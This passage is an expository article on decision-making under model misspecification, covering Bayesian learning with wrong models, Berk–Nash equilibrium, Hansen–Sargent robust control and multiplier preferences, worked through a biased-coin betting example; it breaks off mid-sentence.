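# Decision-making by agents aware that their models may be misspecified

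## Learning from models that are all wrong

The theory of decision-making under model misspecification is about agents whose probability models are all false to some degree. A central bank, for example, sets interest rates using a few model economies, none of which describes the real one exactly. A firm prices its goods as if its demand curve were a straight line. Many such agents know that their models are approximations, but they still have to choose. The theory covers how they should use that knowledge and what they lose by ignoring it.

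In the 1960s statisticians established where Bayesian learning ends up when none of the candidate models is true. Game theorists later studied how a false belief can last when the actions of the person who holds it produce the evidence. Around 2000 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used ideas from control engineering to choose policies that still work when the model is wrong. Much of the work on learning, though, concerns an agent that never doubts its list of models, and the case for caution depends on what happens to that agent.

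### Bayes' rule and relative entropy

A model, in this literature, gives a probability distribution over outcomes for each action the agent might take. The agent has a set Q of structured models, meaning models it has substantive reasons to consider, such as demand curves with various slopes. It begins with a prior, a set of weights on the members of Q that add up to one. After each observation it multiplies every model's weight by the probability of that observation under the model, then rescales so that the weights again add up to one. This is Bayes' rule. An agent that updates in this way, always picks the action with the highest expected utility and never doubts Q is a naive learner. Its models are misspecified if the true process, written p*, lies outside Q. (Being unsure which member of Q is true, while taking for granted that one of them is, is a separate problem that economists call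 ambiguity.)

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a very simple example. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The agent considers only two models, which put the probability of heads at 0.9 and 0.4, and gives each a weight of one half. Every round it bets on heads, bets on tails or stays out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The agent sees the result of every toss, even when it stays out.

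Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.4 model against the 0.9 model by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. After ten tosses with the typical six heads and four tails, the odds are therefore about ten to one in favour of 0.4, and after a hundred tosses in the same proportion they are about ten billion to one.

The quantity that decides this race is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and a model q it is

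R(p||q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y and the logarithm is natural. In words, it is the average log-likelihood advantage of p over q when p generates the data. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For the coin:

- model 0.9: 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311
- model 0.4: 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

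The difference, 0.230, is the average amount by which each toss shifts the log odds in favour of 0.4. Over ten tosses the average shift is 2.3, which multiplies the odds by e^2.3, or about ten, as before.

Relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The 0.9 model misses the true probability by 0.3 and the 0.4 model misses it by 0.2, yet the relative entropy for the 0.9 model is almost four times as large. This is because tails come up four times in ten but the 0.9 model gives tails a probability of only 0.1, so each one counts heavily against it. Relative entropy is also asymmetric: if the true probability of heads were 0.9 and the model put it at 0.6, the relative entropy would be 0.226 instead of 0.311.

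### Berk's result

What happens with the coin happens in general. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for two models, q₁ and q₂. After t observations, Bayes' rule puts the odds of q₁ against q₂ at the prior odds multiplied by

exp(−t × [A(q₁) − A(q₂)]),

where A(q) is the average, over the observations so far, of log [p*(y)/q(y)]. By the law of large numbers A(q) approaches R(p*||q). So if q₁ has the higher relative entropy, the exponent falls without limit and the weight on q₁ goes to zero. The prior odds make no difference in the end, provided that neither model started with a weight of zero.

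Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general theorem that, under certain conditions, beliefs end up confined to the models in Q closest to the truth in relative entropy, even when all the models are wrong. A recent survey, Esponda and Pouzo (2026), *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, also gives a rate. The weight on any group of models at least some fixed distance from the best-fitting ones shrinks exponentially in the number of observations, and it shrinks faster the larger the gap in relative entropy between the best model in the group and the best in Q. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to sets of models that a finite list of parameters cannot describe.

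If Q contains the truth, the truth's relative entropy is zero and the theorem reduces to the familiar result that a Bayesian learns the truth. A learner whose models are all wrong still becomes certain, or nearly certain, of something false.

Beliefs need not settle when two models tie for best fit, an exception that also goes back to Berk. Suppose the coin is fair and Q contains 0.25 and 0.75. Each head moves the log odds a fixed step in one direction and each tail moves them the same step in the other, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift. The learner will swing forever between being almost sure of 0.25 and almost sure of 0.75.

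### The best fit and the worst bet

The coin in the earlier example has a 0.6 chance of heads. The naive learner starts by averaging its two models, 0.4 and 0.9, which puts the chance of heads at 0.65. It correctly bets on heads and earns 0.2 a round on average. Once its weight on the 0.4 model passes 0.8, it thinks tails more likely and switches its bet. A tail on the first toss is enough to cause this. In the long run the learner becomes practically certain of the 0.4 model and bets on tails every time. It then expects to gain 0.2 a round but loses 0.2 a round on average, when it could have avoided any loss by not betting.

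The 0.9 model fits much worse, but it would have kept the learner betting on heads and making a profit. The bet depends only on whether the probability of heads is above or below one half. Relative entropy measures fit to the data without accounting for that threshold or for payoffs. Lanzani concludes that good statistical fit does not necessarily produce good decisions.

A wrong model can also be harmless. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo's original paper, a taxpayer faces a progressive tax schedule but believes that the marginal rate is constant. If she assumes that tax is proportional to income, she learns the average rate, which is lower than the marginal rate, and works too much. If her linear model also allows an intercept, and the shocks to her income are normally distributed, the slope she learns equals the true expected marginal rate at the effort she chooses. Her effort is then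 optimal, although her model of the tax schedule is still wrong. The harm therefore depends on whether the model is wrong in a way that matters for the choice, and the learner cannot tell this from how well the model fits.

### When actions produce the evidence

The coin behaves the same whatever the agent does, but actions usually affect what the agent sees, so a belief can shape the data that would test it. Game theorists call a resting point of this process a self-confirming equilibrium if each action is optimal given the agent's beliefs and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium. The beliefs may still be quite wrong about actions nobody takes. Battigalli (2012), in *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali*, traces the idea to his undergraduate thesis of 1987, where he called it conjectural equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg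 (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, arrived at it independently under the present name.

Suppose, for example, that the agent in the betting game sees a toss only when it bets, and can bet only on heads. Q now contains the true chance of heads, 0.6, and a false one, 0.3, and the agent gives the false one a weight of 0.8. It then puts the chance of heads at 0.36 and expects to lose 0.28 a round by betting. It therefore stays out, sees no tosses, and keeps its belief, although betting would have earned 0.2 a round on average. This is a self-confirming error, a mistaken belief that survives because the behaviour it causes yields no data against it. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call such beliefs about untried actions superstitions. More data would correct this one, since Q contains the true value and a few dozen trial bets would probably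 reveal it. A patient agent might well think those bets worth the expected loss.

The learner who bets on tails is in a different position. It has all the data it could want, and they contradict it: heads come up 60 per cent of the time when it expects 40. No self-confirming equilibrium exists in that game, because no model in Q matches the coin. To describe where such an agent comes to rest, Esponda and Pouzo proposed Berk–Nash equilibrium. For a single agent that repeats an action a, Lanzani sets the two definitions side by side. Both require a to maximise expected utility under some belief over Q. They differ in which models that belief may include:

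- self-confirming equilibrium: only models q with q(·|a) = p*(·|a), a perfect fit to the outcomes of a
- Berk–Nash equilibrium: only models q that minimise R(p*(·|a)||q(·|a)) over Q, the best fit available, however poor

Betting on tails is a Berk–Nash equilibrium of the coin game. When the agent mixes several actions, Esponda and Pouzo weight the relative entropy for each action by how often the agent takes it, so a model's wrong predictions about actions the agent never takes have no effect. They also prove that if Q contains the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming.

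The two notions can coincide even when Q leaves the truth out, and this case is the most difficult for a learner that hopes to detect its own mistakes. The survey by Esponda and Pouzo includes a simple version of a model of overconfidence due to Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack. A worker's output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. She overrates her ability, never questions that rating, and learns only about the return. Suppose that her true ability is 1, that she believes it is 2, that the true return is 1, and that effort a costs a²/2. The best effort would be 1. At that effort she produces 2 on average instead of the 3 she expected, and she concludes that the return is only 2/3. So she cuts her effort to 2/3. Output again falls short of her expectation, though by less, and she lowers her estimate of the return to 0.625. Her effort and her estimate both eventually settle at about 0.618,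 where she expects an average output of about 1.618 and gets it. Her effort is then almost 40 per cent too low, but her observations fit her false model perfectly. Only a different level of effort would expose the error, and given her beliefs she has no reason to try one.

Esponda and Pouzo show that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge. In an example they take from Nyarko, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and on average sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. She believes that demand is linear, but the demand curves she considers don't include the one that passes through both points. While she charges 2, her best-fitting curve implies that she would sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100 instead of 68, which leads her to raise the price. While she charges 10, she earns 20, but every best-fitting curve implies revenue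 of more than 50 at the low price, which leads her back to 2. In the only equilibrium, she charges 10 one time in 36 over the long run and believes that the two prices are equally good, although the true revenues are 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one.

*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) states the same two conditions for Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. In these processes, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the framework to AI safety and concludes that one can guarantee a system's safety only if every action that its world models could sustain in the long run is aligned.

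### Doubting the whole set

After a thousand tosses the naive learner has seen about 600 heads. The 0.4 model predicts about 400, with a standard deviation of about 15. A statistician would reject a model that missed by thirteen standard deviations, but the learner keeps it because Bayes' rule compares the members of Q only with one another. Both models fit the data badly, but rescaling the weights to add up to one cancels the failure they share, so the model that fits less badly ends up with nearly all the weight.

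The coin example is contrived, since anyone would think of adding 0.6 to the list. But a central bank cannot add the true process of inflation and output to its list, because nobody knows how to write it down, and a longer list helps only if one of its models is close to the truth in the respects that matter. A better defence of the naive learner is that it was meant to describe how agents behave. Esponda and Pouzo say in their survey that it is natural to assume an agent has no doubts when its error is a bias it does not recognise in itself. They add that many agents do know their models are approximations, and they include the right decision theory for such agents among the questions that researchers are now taking up. Lanzani rejects the naive learner as a standard of rationality because it can do worse in the long run than a safe option it had all along.

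Suppose the learner suspects that every model in Q is wrong but keeps updating within Q because it has nothing better. Should it still bet on tails, and how much should it trust the model that fits best?

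## Robust control and multiplier preferences

Hansen and Sargent let the agent keep the model that fits best, but have it judge every choice by how the choice would fare if that model were somewhat wrong. They set out the criterion in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001) and in a book seven years later. It starts from a single reference model q. In the coin game this is the 0.4 model, of which the naive learner becomes practically certain. (An agent that still takes several models seriously needs an extension of the criterion.)

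The criterion describes a game. The agent picks an action, and an imagined adversary then replaces q with some other distribution p in order to lower the agent's expected utility. The adversary has to pay for the change, at a price λ for each unit of relative entropy between p and q. The value of an action is therefore

min over p of { E_p[u] + λR(p||q) },

and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Economists call preferences of this kind multiplier preferences.

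The adversary is a device for finding where a choice is vulnerable to model error, and the agent need not believe that anyone is working against it. The penalty λR(p||q) discourages distortions p that are far from the agent's model q. R(p||q) is the average rate at which data from p would build up evidence against q, so distortions with small penalties would be hard to detect. A high λ penalizes every distortion heavily and suits an agent that trusts its model. The reciprocal, κ = 1/λ, measures the agent's concern about misspecification.

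### The worst-case model

Finding the adversary's best reply takes only a few lines. Let u(y) be the utility of outcome y under the action in question. If the adversary adds a little probability to outcome y, the objective changes at the rate

u(y) + λ log[p(y)/q(y)] + λ.

At the minimum this rate is the same for every outcome. Otherwise the adversary could do better by moving probability from an outcome with a higher rate to one with a lower rate. So log[p(y)/q(y)] equals −u(y)/λ plus a constant, and since probabilities add up to one, the worst-case model is

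p̂(y) = q(y) exp(−u(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

To get the value, solve this equation for u(y), which gives u(y) = −λ log Z − λ log[p̂(y)/q(y)]. For any p at all, the adversary's objective then becomes

E_p[u] + λR(p||q) = −λ log Z + λR(p||p̂).

The last term is zero if p equals p̂ and positive otherwise. Hence p̂ is the only minimiser, and the robust value of the action is

−λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

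Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, give the same two formulas and describe the distortion as exponential tilting. It multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that depends on utility divided by λ, which shifts probability from high-utility outcomes to low-utility ones.

### The bet on tails

The bet on tails wins or loses 1, and under the 0.4 model it is worth 0.2 on average. The formulas give these values as the agent's doubt increases:

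| Penalty λ | Concern κ | Chance of heads in the worst-case model | Robust value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.449 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.499 | 0.102 |
| 2.47 | 0.405 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.831 | −0.269 |
| 0.2 | 5 | above 0.999 | −0.817 |

Staying out is worth 0 at every λ, so the agent gives up the bet once its robust value falls below 0. The robust value is 0 when Z = 1, which for this bet means 0.4e^κ + 0.6e^(−κ) = 1. One solution is κ = 0, where there is no distortion, and the other is κ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, or λ ≈ 2.47. At the second solution, the worst-case model gives heads a probability of 0.6. Under that model the bet loses 0.2 on average, and the penalty, 2.47 × 0.081, adds exactly 0.2 back.

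The true chance of heads is also 0.6, but this is a coincidence. For any bet of this size, the worst-case model at the break-even point swaps the original model's chances of winning and losing, and the true chances in this example happen to be swapped in the same way. The agent doesn't know this, but with any κ above 0.405 it declines the bet and avoids the naive learner's loss of 0.2 a round. If the 0.4 model were right, declining would instead forgo a gain of 0.2 a round.

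The robust agent also misses a profit, because it never bets on heads, whatever its λ. That bet would earn 0.2 a round, but under the 0.4 model it loses 0.2, and the adversary can only make it look worse. Robustness can keep the agent from taking a bad bet, but it cannot lead the agent to a good bet that the 0.4 model rejects, because the adversary starts from that model and shifts probability towards worse outcomes.

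The top and bottom of the table approach two familiar rules. When λ is large, the robust value is approximately

E_q[u] − Var_q(u)/(2λ),

so mild doubt works like a small charge for variance, and the charge vanishes as λ grows without bound. (The variance of the bet is 0.96. At λ = 10 the approximation gives 0.152, against an exact value of 0.151.) What remains is ordinary expected utility under q.

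Let m be the lowest utility possible under q, and q_m its probability. Z is then between q_m exp(−m/λ) and exp(−m/λ), so the robust value lies between m and m + λ log(1/q_m). As λ goes to zero, the bounds converge to m, and the agent judges each action by the worst outcome with positive probability under q. If utility has no lower bound, the value of some actions can be minus infinity even at a positive λ, and the criterion then cannot rank those actions against one another. *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) therefore allows only penalties high enough to keep the objective finite.

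### Older than the doubt

Control engineers used the formula −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)] before economists used it to express distrust of a model. Hansen and colleagues trace it to Jacobson, who in 1973 began risk-sensitive control, in which an exponential adjustment to the controller's objective makes its decisions respond more strongly to risk. Control theorists later connected this adjustment with robustness to a wrong model. Petersen, James and Dupuis developed a version for systems with random shocks in 2000, and Hansen and colleagues took from it a theorem that links two ways of limiting the adversary. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) give the same history in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*.

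An agent that trusts the 0.4 model completely but strongly dislikes risk can rank bets exactly as an agent that doubts the model does, so observing them decline to bet on tails can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, one has to look at how λ should change from one problem to another, which matters for choosing λ.

### A price or a budget

Instead of penalizing the adversary for relative entropy, one can set a limit on it. The value of an action is then the lowest E_p[u] among all models p with R(p||q) ≤ η, which, loosely speaking, form a ball around q. This is a case of maxmin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case expected utility over a set of models.

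A Lagrange multiplier connects the two forms. For a given action, raising the budget η lowers the worst expected utility, steeply at first and then more gently. The slope is the extra harm the adversary can do per unit of added entropy. An adversary that faces a penalty of λ per unit adds entropy until the extra harm has fallen to λ. So if λ equals the slope at η, the penalized adversary and the budgeted one pick the same worst-case model. For the bet on tails, a budget of 0.081 lets the adversary raise the chance of heads to 0.6, and the slope there is 2.47, the break-even penalty from the table.

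Both adversaries choose the same worst-case model, but the bet is worth −0.2 under the constraint and 0 under the multiplier, because the multiplier criterion adds the entropy penalty λη to the agent's expected utility. An agent using the constraint therefore gives up the bet earlier, as soon as the ball includes a fair coin, at η ≈ 0.020. A fair coin is the multiplier agent's worst case when λ is about 4.93, and at that λ the agent still values the bet at 0.10 and takes it.

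Hansen and colleagues show that the budget and penalty forms rank plans differently but can still lead to the same decision. For every budget, there is some penalty λ at which the multiplier agent has the same best choice. In the coin game, the agent stays out with any budget above 0.020 or any λ below 2.47. Finding a budget that matches a given λ also requires that the game between the agent and the adversary have the same result whichever of them moves first.

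### Decisions over time

Most of the problems that interested Hansen and Sargent run over many periods. The adversary can then distort the probabilities for each period, in a way that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The cost of all these distortions is discounted relative entropy. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues write it as

(1 − β) Σ β^t R(p_t||q_t),

where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and p_t and q_t are the probabilities that the two models give to whole histories up to date t. By the chain rule for relative entropy, this equals the sum of the expected one-period relative entropies, each multiplied by β^t. The multiplier agent's value then follows a recursion, which Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, states in essentially this form:

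V_t = u_t − βλ log E_q[exp(−V_{t+1}/λ)].

This formula replaces u in the single-choice formula with next period's value, V_{t+1}. The adversary now shifts probability towards events that damage the agent's whole future. It therefore distorts the probability of a shock that lowers income permanently far more than that of an equal shock that fades within a year.

Besides reflecting impatience, the discounting of relative entropy lets the adversary choose a permanent error. Suppose the agent's model puts the chance of heads at 0.4 on every toss and the true chance is always 0.6. Each toss adds 0.081 to the relative entropy, so without discounting the total would be infinite and the adversary could never choose this error. With β = 0.99 the total is only about 8.1. Hansen and colleagues discount relative entropy partly because they want the agent to guard against errors that an endless run of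 data would reveal but a long finite run might not.

The budget form is harder to use over time because the agent must track an additional state variable, the amount of relative entropy the adversary has left. At each date, the adversary can use what remains only to distort the probabilities of events that have not yet happened. Under the penalty form, the problem is easier to solve because λ stays fixed and the agent does not need the extra variable.

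### Choosing λ by detection errors

The penalty λ is an amount of utility per unit of relative entropy, and few people have a view on whether 2 or 20 is sensible. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, proposed a way to judge it with statistics. Pick a λ and work out the worst-case model. Then imagine a statistician who has as much data as the agent, gives q and the worst-case model equal odds, and picks whichever makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the average of her two error rates:

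½ Pr(she picks the worst-case model when q is true) + ½ Pr(she picks q when the worst-case model is true).

The detection error probability is one half if the two models are identical and approaches zero if they are easy to tell apart using the data. If λ makes this probability very small, the agent is worrying about a model that the available data could almost certainly rule out.

For the coin at κ = 0.405, the statistician chooses between a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of heads according to which side comes up more often. She is wrong about 15 per cent of the time with 25 tosses and about 2 per cent of the time with 100.

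In many economic models the worst case lowers the average of a normally distributed shock by w standard deviations and changes nothing else. With T observations, the detection-error probability is then Φ(−|w|√T/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 200 quarters of data, Anderson and colleagues calculated a probability of 24 per cent for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, 7.9 per cent for 0.2 and 0.2 per cent for 0.4. They considered shifts somewhat below 0.2 hard to detect and a shift of 0.4 easy to detect.

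Anderson and colleagues could compare these figures with data from financial markets, since |w| in their models is also the extra expected return per unit of risk that investors demand because of their doubts. The observed reward for risk is about 0.25 a quarter, and ordinary risk aversion explains little of it. They concluded that plausible doubt could account for a substantial part of the reward but not all of it.

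QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture that reproduces a 2009 paper by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, works through a full calibration using 235 quarters of American consumption data from after the Second World War. In the reference model, consumption follows a random walk that grows by 0.495 per cent a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. The consumer has logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.995. A detection-error probability of 10 per cent then gives λ ≈ 5.98 and w ≈ −0.167, which means the consumer fears that average growth is 0.41 per cent a quarter instead of 0.495.

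That small difference builds up over the years. She would permanently give up about 8.7 per cent of her consumption to remove the doubt, but only 0.25 per cent to remove the ordinary fluctuations. An economist who assumed that she trusts the model would need a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 34 to explain her behaviour, although her utility is logarithmic and her true coefficient is 1.

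The same lecture shows why λ should vary from one problem to the next. If consumption instead returns to a steady trend after each shock, a detection-error probability of 10 per cent requires a λ of about 1.2, roughly a fifth of the earlier value. Shocks that fade do less lasting harm, so the adversary must face a smaller penalty to produce a distortion that is equally hard to detect. Anderson and colleagues point out that risk aversion should presumably stay the same when the environment changes, while a λ that expresses doubt about the model should move with the detection-error probability.

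There is some evidence for this. Tallarini had found that matching American asset returns required a risk aversion of about 50 with the random walk and about 75 with the steady trend, even though risk aversion should be a fixed trait of the consumer. In the QuantEcon calculation, both versions match the reward for risk at almost the same detection-error probability.

### Is λ still arbitrary?

Choosing λ through the detection-error probability still leaves an arbitrary choice, because nothing in the theory justifies 10 per cent in particular. In the random-walk calibration, 20 per cent gives a λ of about 9.1 and 5 per cent gives about 4.7, so the penalty on distortion nearly halves within a range that many statisticians would accept. But an error rate, unlike λ, has a meaning that carries over from coins to consumption. Hansen and Miao observe that the axioms behind such preferences offer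 little guidance on how to carry these parameters from one setting to another.

Anderson and colleagues admit that their test is simpler than a real inquiry, because it compares only two models, gives them equal odds, treats both errors as equally bad and fixes the sample size. The coin game points to a more serious weakness, which is that the test measures how far apart q and its worst-case model are, but not whether q fits the data the agent has seen.

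Suppose the agent always sets λ so that the detection-error probability is 10 per cent. After about forty tosses, the worst-case chance of heads is 0.6, the break-even point. With more tosses, the worst-case model has to move closer to 0.4 to stay equally hard to detect, so κ falls below 0.405 and the agent goes back to betting on tails. The agent becomes more confident in q with every toss, even though 60 per cent of the tosses come up heads. Using detection errors to set λ is reasonable when q describes the past well and the agent is worried about small departures from it. If q already fits badly, this method can remove the agent's doubts about q when they are most justified.

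Another reply to the objection is to stop looking for one correct λ. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent suggest varying the penalty and watching how the decision and the worst-case model change. For the coin, this shows that the bet on tails is worth taking unless the chance of heads might be as high as about 0.6. Someone who knows where the coin came from can judge whether that is likely without an opinion about λ. This seems the most useful way to treat λ when a person makes an important decision once, but an agent that has to act thousands of times with nobody to consult still needs a specific value.

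### Outcomes that the model rules out

Whatever the value of λ, the agent ignores any event to which q gives probability zero. Relative entropy is infinite for any p that gives such an event a positive probability, so the adversary never chooses such a p. Suppose the coin could land on its edge, and that anyone who had bet would then lose 100. If q gives this outcome probability zero, the robust value of the bet does not change, and even the most fearful agent expects to lose no more than 1.

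The criterion is very sensitive to the seemingly easy remedy of giving the edge some tiny probability. At κ = 0.405, the bet on tails was worth 0, but its value drops to about −32 if q gives the edge a probability of one in a trillion. Ordinary expected utility would hardly change. The decision thus depends on whether the modeler gave the edge a probability of zero or one in a trillion, and nobody has data to settle which is right.

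Hansen and colleagues impose the restriction because they want the agent to fear errors that are hard to detect in a finite sample, and an event with zero probability under q would prove q wrong the first time it happened. This is a good defence if the first occurrence does little damage, but a poor one if it is the disaster the agent should have feared.

The restriction is stronger in continuous time, which much of this literature uses. An observer who can watch a price or an income continuously can learn its volatility exactly from an arbitrarily short record, but needs years to estimate its trend. A model with the wrong volatility is therefore infinitely far from q in relative entropy, so Anderson and colleagues let the adversary change the trend of a continuous process but not its volatility. An agent in such a model can worry that growth will be slower than it expects, but not that ordinary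 fluctuations will be larger.

Other measures of the gap between models avoid the problem. Hansen and Sargent mention Wasserstein divergences, which measure how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another, and which can be finite even for outcomes that q rules out. They work mainly with relative entropy and related measures, which don't depend on the units used to record outcomes and some of which are directly linked to statistical tests. An agent that used a Wasserstein divergence instead could guard against the coin landing on its edge, but it would need another way to decide how much misspecification to guard against.

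## Doubt about which model is right and doubt about all of them

The multiplier criterion starts from a single reference model, but many decision-makers have several. A government that sets climate policy can consult several climate models, which give different estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. The government does not know which model is closest to the truth, and it also knows that all of them simplify the climate. More data may show which model is closest without reducing the government's doubt about all of them.

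Hansen and Marinacci (2017), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, divide uncertainty into three parts:

- risk is uncertainty within a model: the outcome is open, but the model gives its probabilities
- ambiguity is uncertainty across models: the agent does not know how much weight each one deserves
- misspecification is uncertainty about the models themselves: the agent knows that they are approximations, but not where they go wrong

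In the coin game, an agent that is sure the chance of heads is 0.4 faces only risk. If it is sure the chance is either 0.4 or 0.9, it also faces ambiguity. If it suspects the chance is neither, it faces misspecification as well. In Hansen and Sargent's Bayesian terms, ambiguity is doubt about the prior, and misspecification is doubt about the likelihoods, the probabilities that each model gives to the data.

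### Ellsberg's urn

Economists studied ambiguity long before they studied misspecification, mostly through a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) gives the three-colour version. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

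No single set of probabilities justifies both choices. The first makes sense only if black is less likely than red. The second makes sense only if black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, which requires black to be more likely than red because yellow is on both sides. Formenti regards this common pair of choices as defensible, at least when the stakes are high.

Maxmin accounts for both. If a win is worth 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 at worst, while a bet on black could be worth 0 because the urn may hold no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is always worth 2/3, while "red or yellow" could be worth as little as 1/3. The statistician Abraham Wald applied this rule to a given set of models, and Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied axioms for a version of it in 1989.

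Smooth ambiguity preferences, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, are less extreme. The agent puts a weight μ(q) on each model and ranks actions by

Σ μ(q) φ(E_q[u]),

where φ is an increasing function that bends downwards. Because of the bend, a low expected utility under one model counts for more than an equally large gain under another. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary Bayesian expected utility, and as φ bends more sharply, the rule approaches maxmin.

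Neither rule allows for the possibility that every model on the list is wrong. This does no harm in Ellsberg's urn, because the number of black balls must be between 0 and 60, so one of the 61 possible compositions must be correct. But nobody can guarantee that a list of climate models includes a correct one.

### A penalty for leaving the set

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues combine maxmin with Hansen and Sargent's adversary. The agent has a set Q of structured models, and the adversary may choose any distribution p at all, but pays according to how far p lies from the set. The value of an action is

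V = min over p of { E_p[u] + C(p, Q) }, where C(p, Q) = min over q in Q of c(p, q).

Here c(p, q), for example λR(p||q), measures the gap between two distributions. The penalty C(p, Q) is the gap between p and the nearest structured model, so it is zero for every member of Q and positive for everything else. With relative entropy, a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads is 0.081 away from the set {0.4, 0.9}, whose nearest member is 0.4. A coin with a 0.8 chance is only 0.044 away, because it is close to 0.9.

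The distributions outside Q are unstructured models. Nobody has a reason to believe any particular one, and the agent uses them only to test how its choice would fare if the structured models were wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call them a "protective belt" around Q. The nearer an unstructured model is to Q, the more it can affect the decision.

The agent can minimise over p and q in either order, so it can compute an action's robust value separately for each structured model, as in the single-model case, and then take the lowest. The outer minimum, over q, accounts for ambiguity, and the inner minimum, over p, accounts for misspecification. When λ is infinite, the adversary can only choose models in Q, so the criterion reduces to maxmin over Q.

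### The axioms

The argument for this criterion starts from two rankings of the available actions. The mental preference contains only comparisons that the agent could defend to others, so it may be incomplete. The behavioural preference governs what the agent does and has to be complete, because in the end the agent must choose. Two axioms connect them:

- consistency: if the mental preference ranks one action above another, so does the behavioural preference
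- caution: unless the mental preference ranks an uncertain action at least as high as a sure outcome, the agent takes the sure outcome

In the coin example with λ = 2, a bet on heads has a robust value of 0.68 under the 0.9 model and −0.42 under the 0.4 model. The agent cannot justify either betting or staying out as the better choice, so it stays out as a precaution.

Two coherence axioms tie the preferences to Q. Under objective coherence, the agent is indifferent between two actions that give the same result with probability one according to every structured model. This imposes the same limitation as relative entropy. If every structured model rules out the coin landing on its edge, the agent must ignore what happens in that case. But Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that their theorem still holds without this axiom, and the penalty can then be finite even for distributions that every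 structured model rules out.

Under subjective coherence, an agent can't value an action above its expected utility under any structured model. If 0.4 is in Q, for example, a bet on tails can't be worth more than 0.2, its expected utility under that model, so the agent must prefer any sure amount above 0.2 to the bet. The same limit holds for every mixture of structured models. For any other distribution, the agent values at least one action above its expected utility under that distribution.

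The remaining axioms keep the agent's preferences consistent across different sets Q. Removing a model from Q never overturns a ranking that the agent could already defend. A ranking that holds under each model alone also holds for the set. There are also technical continuity conditions.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that preferences satisfy all these axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a penalty function c, the same for all sets Q, such that

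- the mental preference ranks action f at least as high as action g exactly when the robust value of f is at least that of g under every q in Q
- the behavioural preference ranks actions by V

The preferences determine u up to its zero point and unit of measurement, and they determine c once these are fixed. Singling out relative entropy requires axioms beyond those of the theorem.

### Why the size of the stakes matters

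Classical expected utility theory rests on the independence axiom, which requires an agent that prefers f to g to also prefer a lottery between f and some third option to the same lottery with g in place of f. Certainty independence, the weaker axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler used, requires this only when the third option is a sure outcome. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues weaken this axiom further and show that doing so is necessary.

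Suppose that Q contains only the 0.4 model and that λ is 2. A bet on tails at the usual stakes has a robust value of −0.046, so the agent declines it. Mixing the bet half and half with staying out halves the stakes in utility terms. This smaller bet has a robust value of 0.039, so the agent takes it. These choices violate certainty independence, which requires the agent to accept both bets or neither.

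Halving the stakes has the same effect on the agent's choice as doubling the penalty, since

min over p of { ½E_p[u] + C(p, Q) } = ½ × min over p of { E_p[u] + 2C(p, Q) }.

If the agent always valued the half-sized bet at half the full one, doubling the penalty C would make no difference. The penalty could then only be zero or infinite. Subjective coherence already excludes zero for any distribution outside Q and its mixtures, so the penalty there would be infinite. The adversary could then choose only distributions in that set, and the agent would follow maxmin over Q. It would be indifferent to misspecification even if it knew that all its models were wrong.

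An agent that does fear misspecification must sometimes reject an action that all its models recommend. The paper proves that following the models whenever they agree is the same as following maxmin over Q. But with relative entropy, if two bets offer the same pair of prizes and the first is more likely to win under every structured model, the agent never prefers the second. It may refuse to bet on tails, but if it trusts the 0.4 model enough to use it and has to bet on one side, it bets on tails.

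### Two forms with simple formulas

With relative entropy as the measure, the criterion becomes

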